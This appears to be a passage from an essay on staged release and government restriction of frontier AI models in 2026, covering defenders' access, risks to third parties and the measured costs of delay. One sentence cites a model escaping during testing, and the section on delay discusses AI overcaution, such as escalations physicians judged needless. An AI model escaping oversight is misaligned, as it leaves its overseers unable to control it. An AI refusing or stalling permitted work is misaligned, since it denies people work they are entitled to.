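The rule reaches the best outcome in a model where the algorithm already exists when the regulator steps in. This leaves out the incentive to build something too risky, which was the reason approval was not enough in the earlier version. The paper also judges outcomes by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. An overly fearful regulator would block useful systems and still appear to be following the best policy. If nobody can undo a release, testing on users loses its value in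 the model, and the regulator must decide at the outset whether to allow the release.

### The dispute over access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that Fable had been unavailable for two weeks by then.

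Much of the opposition concerned the effect on people who protect computer systems. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a temporary step but objected to making government control of access the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from customers and cyber defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this argument, but iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that others shared its concern about defenders.

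In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, gives figures for what defenders stood to lose. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release, all found by Mythos. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97 (6%). He concludes that the scarce resource is people's capacity to sort and fix flaws.

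That conclusion also weakens his case against restricting access. If most projects can't keep up with the flaws they already know about, a model that finds more will help only a little in the short term. A security researcher quoted in CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* said similarly that AI had for months been finding more bugs than people could deal with. Delay does the most harm where a team is ready to use the model, as Firefox's was, so giving such teams early access avoids much of that harm.

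Another objection is that one developer's caution doesn't stop its rivals. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Such a small difference could easily be chance. Around the time of the shutdown, two Chinese developers released strong models whose weights anyone could download. Krikorian acknowledges that this doesn't prove the models matched Mythos, and that restrictions can buy some time.

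The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* predicts that rivals will develop similar hacking abilities sooner or later, and supports giving software companies a head start for that reason. If a rival is six weeks behind, delaying general release by six weeks helps only if defenders fix important flaws during that time, and a shutdown that also cuts off defenders' access wastes it.

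Supporters of early release also argue that it exposes faults. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, said on IBM's podcast that putting a model "out in the wild" lets everyone discover the real problems so that developers can fix them. OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or real workflow. These arguments for learning through use are strongest when the developer can correct the system afterwards, which isn't possible once people have their own copies of a model's weights.

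The evidence on harm changed during the year. In May, security practitioners told CNA that the fears about Mythos were overblown. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people had begun to call "Black October". This supports more caution, though disclosures are an imperfect measure of harm because they also include flaws that defenders find and report.

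### Risks to people outside the trial

People who never agreed to a trial may be harmed by it. In the 2026 model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a household can avoid some risks by not buying the algorithm, but it can't avoid harm caused by other people's use. In the refund example, if the assistant turned out to be bad, it would make 210 wrong decisions during the two-week small release, while reviewers would make 28 on the same requests. With full release, the assistant would make 2,100 and reviewers would make 280. The 26-week totals subtract the customers' losses from the retailer's savings as though both fell to the same person.

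The retailer can reduce this unfairness by letting customers ask for a human decision and compensating those the assistant treated wrongly. The developer of a hacking model can't do the same for the victims of an attack, who may have no connection to its customers.

Releasing a model to fewer users lowers the chance of a disaster but doesn't limit the damage that one user can do. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a model to cause a disaster. With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%, and with 10,000 users it is about 63%. A model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, can do harm before it has any customers.

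The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees releasing a model to the public as less risky than using it to build its successor. Amodei had proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model this way, and *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises Patel's suggestion that the wait should begin only when the public receives the model. In Patel's view, a developer that can't prevent the public from misusing a model certainly shouldn't use it to build a more powerful one.

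Releasing a model to the public before using it internally would let outsiders find faults before the company relies on it for its most consequential work. But the risks of public release and internal use can have different causes. A model that follows instructions faithfully may be dangerous in the hands of criminals and fairly safe with a company's own researchers. Releasing that model first would expose the public to misuse, which has little to do with whether the model can be trusted to help build its successor.

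### Measured costs of delay and overcaution

There is little direct evidence of how much caution reduces the speed and usefulness of AI systems. In Utah's prescription pilot, physicians judged 31% of the system's escalations overcautious, but this figure doesn't show how long patients waited or whether anyone missed a dose.

The German mammography study gives a clearer estimate. Radiologists who read every examination the AI had tagged "normal" would spend about 84 hours for each cancer they found. A screening programme can compare this with what those hours would achieve elsewhere, such as shortening the wait for women with symptoms.

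Fear of future rules can also slow innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. But patents are only a rough measure of what patients lost, since some of the missing inventions might have been unsafe or of little use.

GPT-2, which was released in stages over nine months, is the usual example of needless delay. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never occurred, and quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work. Both points suggest that the delay had little benefit, but neither shows how much people lost by waiting.

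The cost of a delay is even harder to estimate when its length is uncertain. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic could extend its current delay if he was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Extending the delay is sensible if the safeguards aren't ready, but the uncertainty leaves customers without a fixed date to plan around.

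The retailer can measure the cost of delay by comparing its canary requests with the rest. If the assistant turns out to save 5 per decision, the retailer gives up 33,250 for each week it stays at the 500-request stage, because the assistant could have made 6,650 other decisions alone. The retailer should stay another week only if it expects the extra evidence to be worth at least that much.
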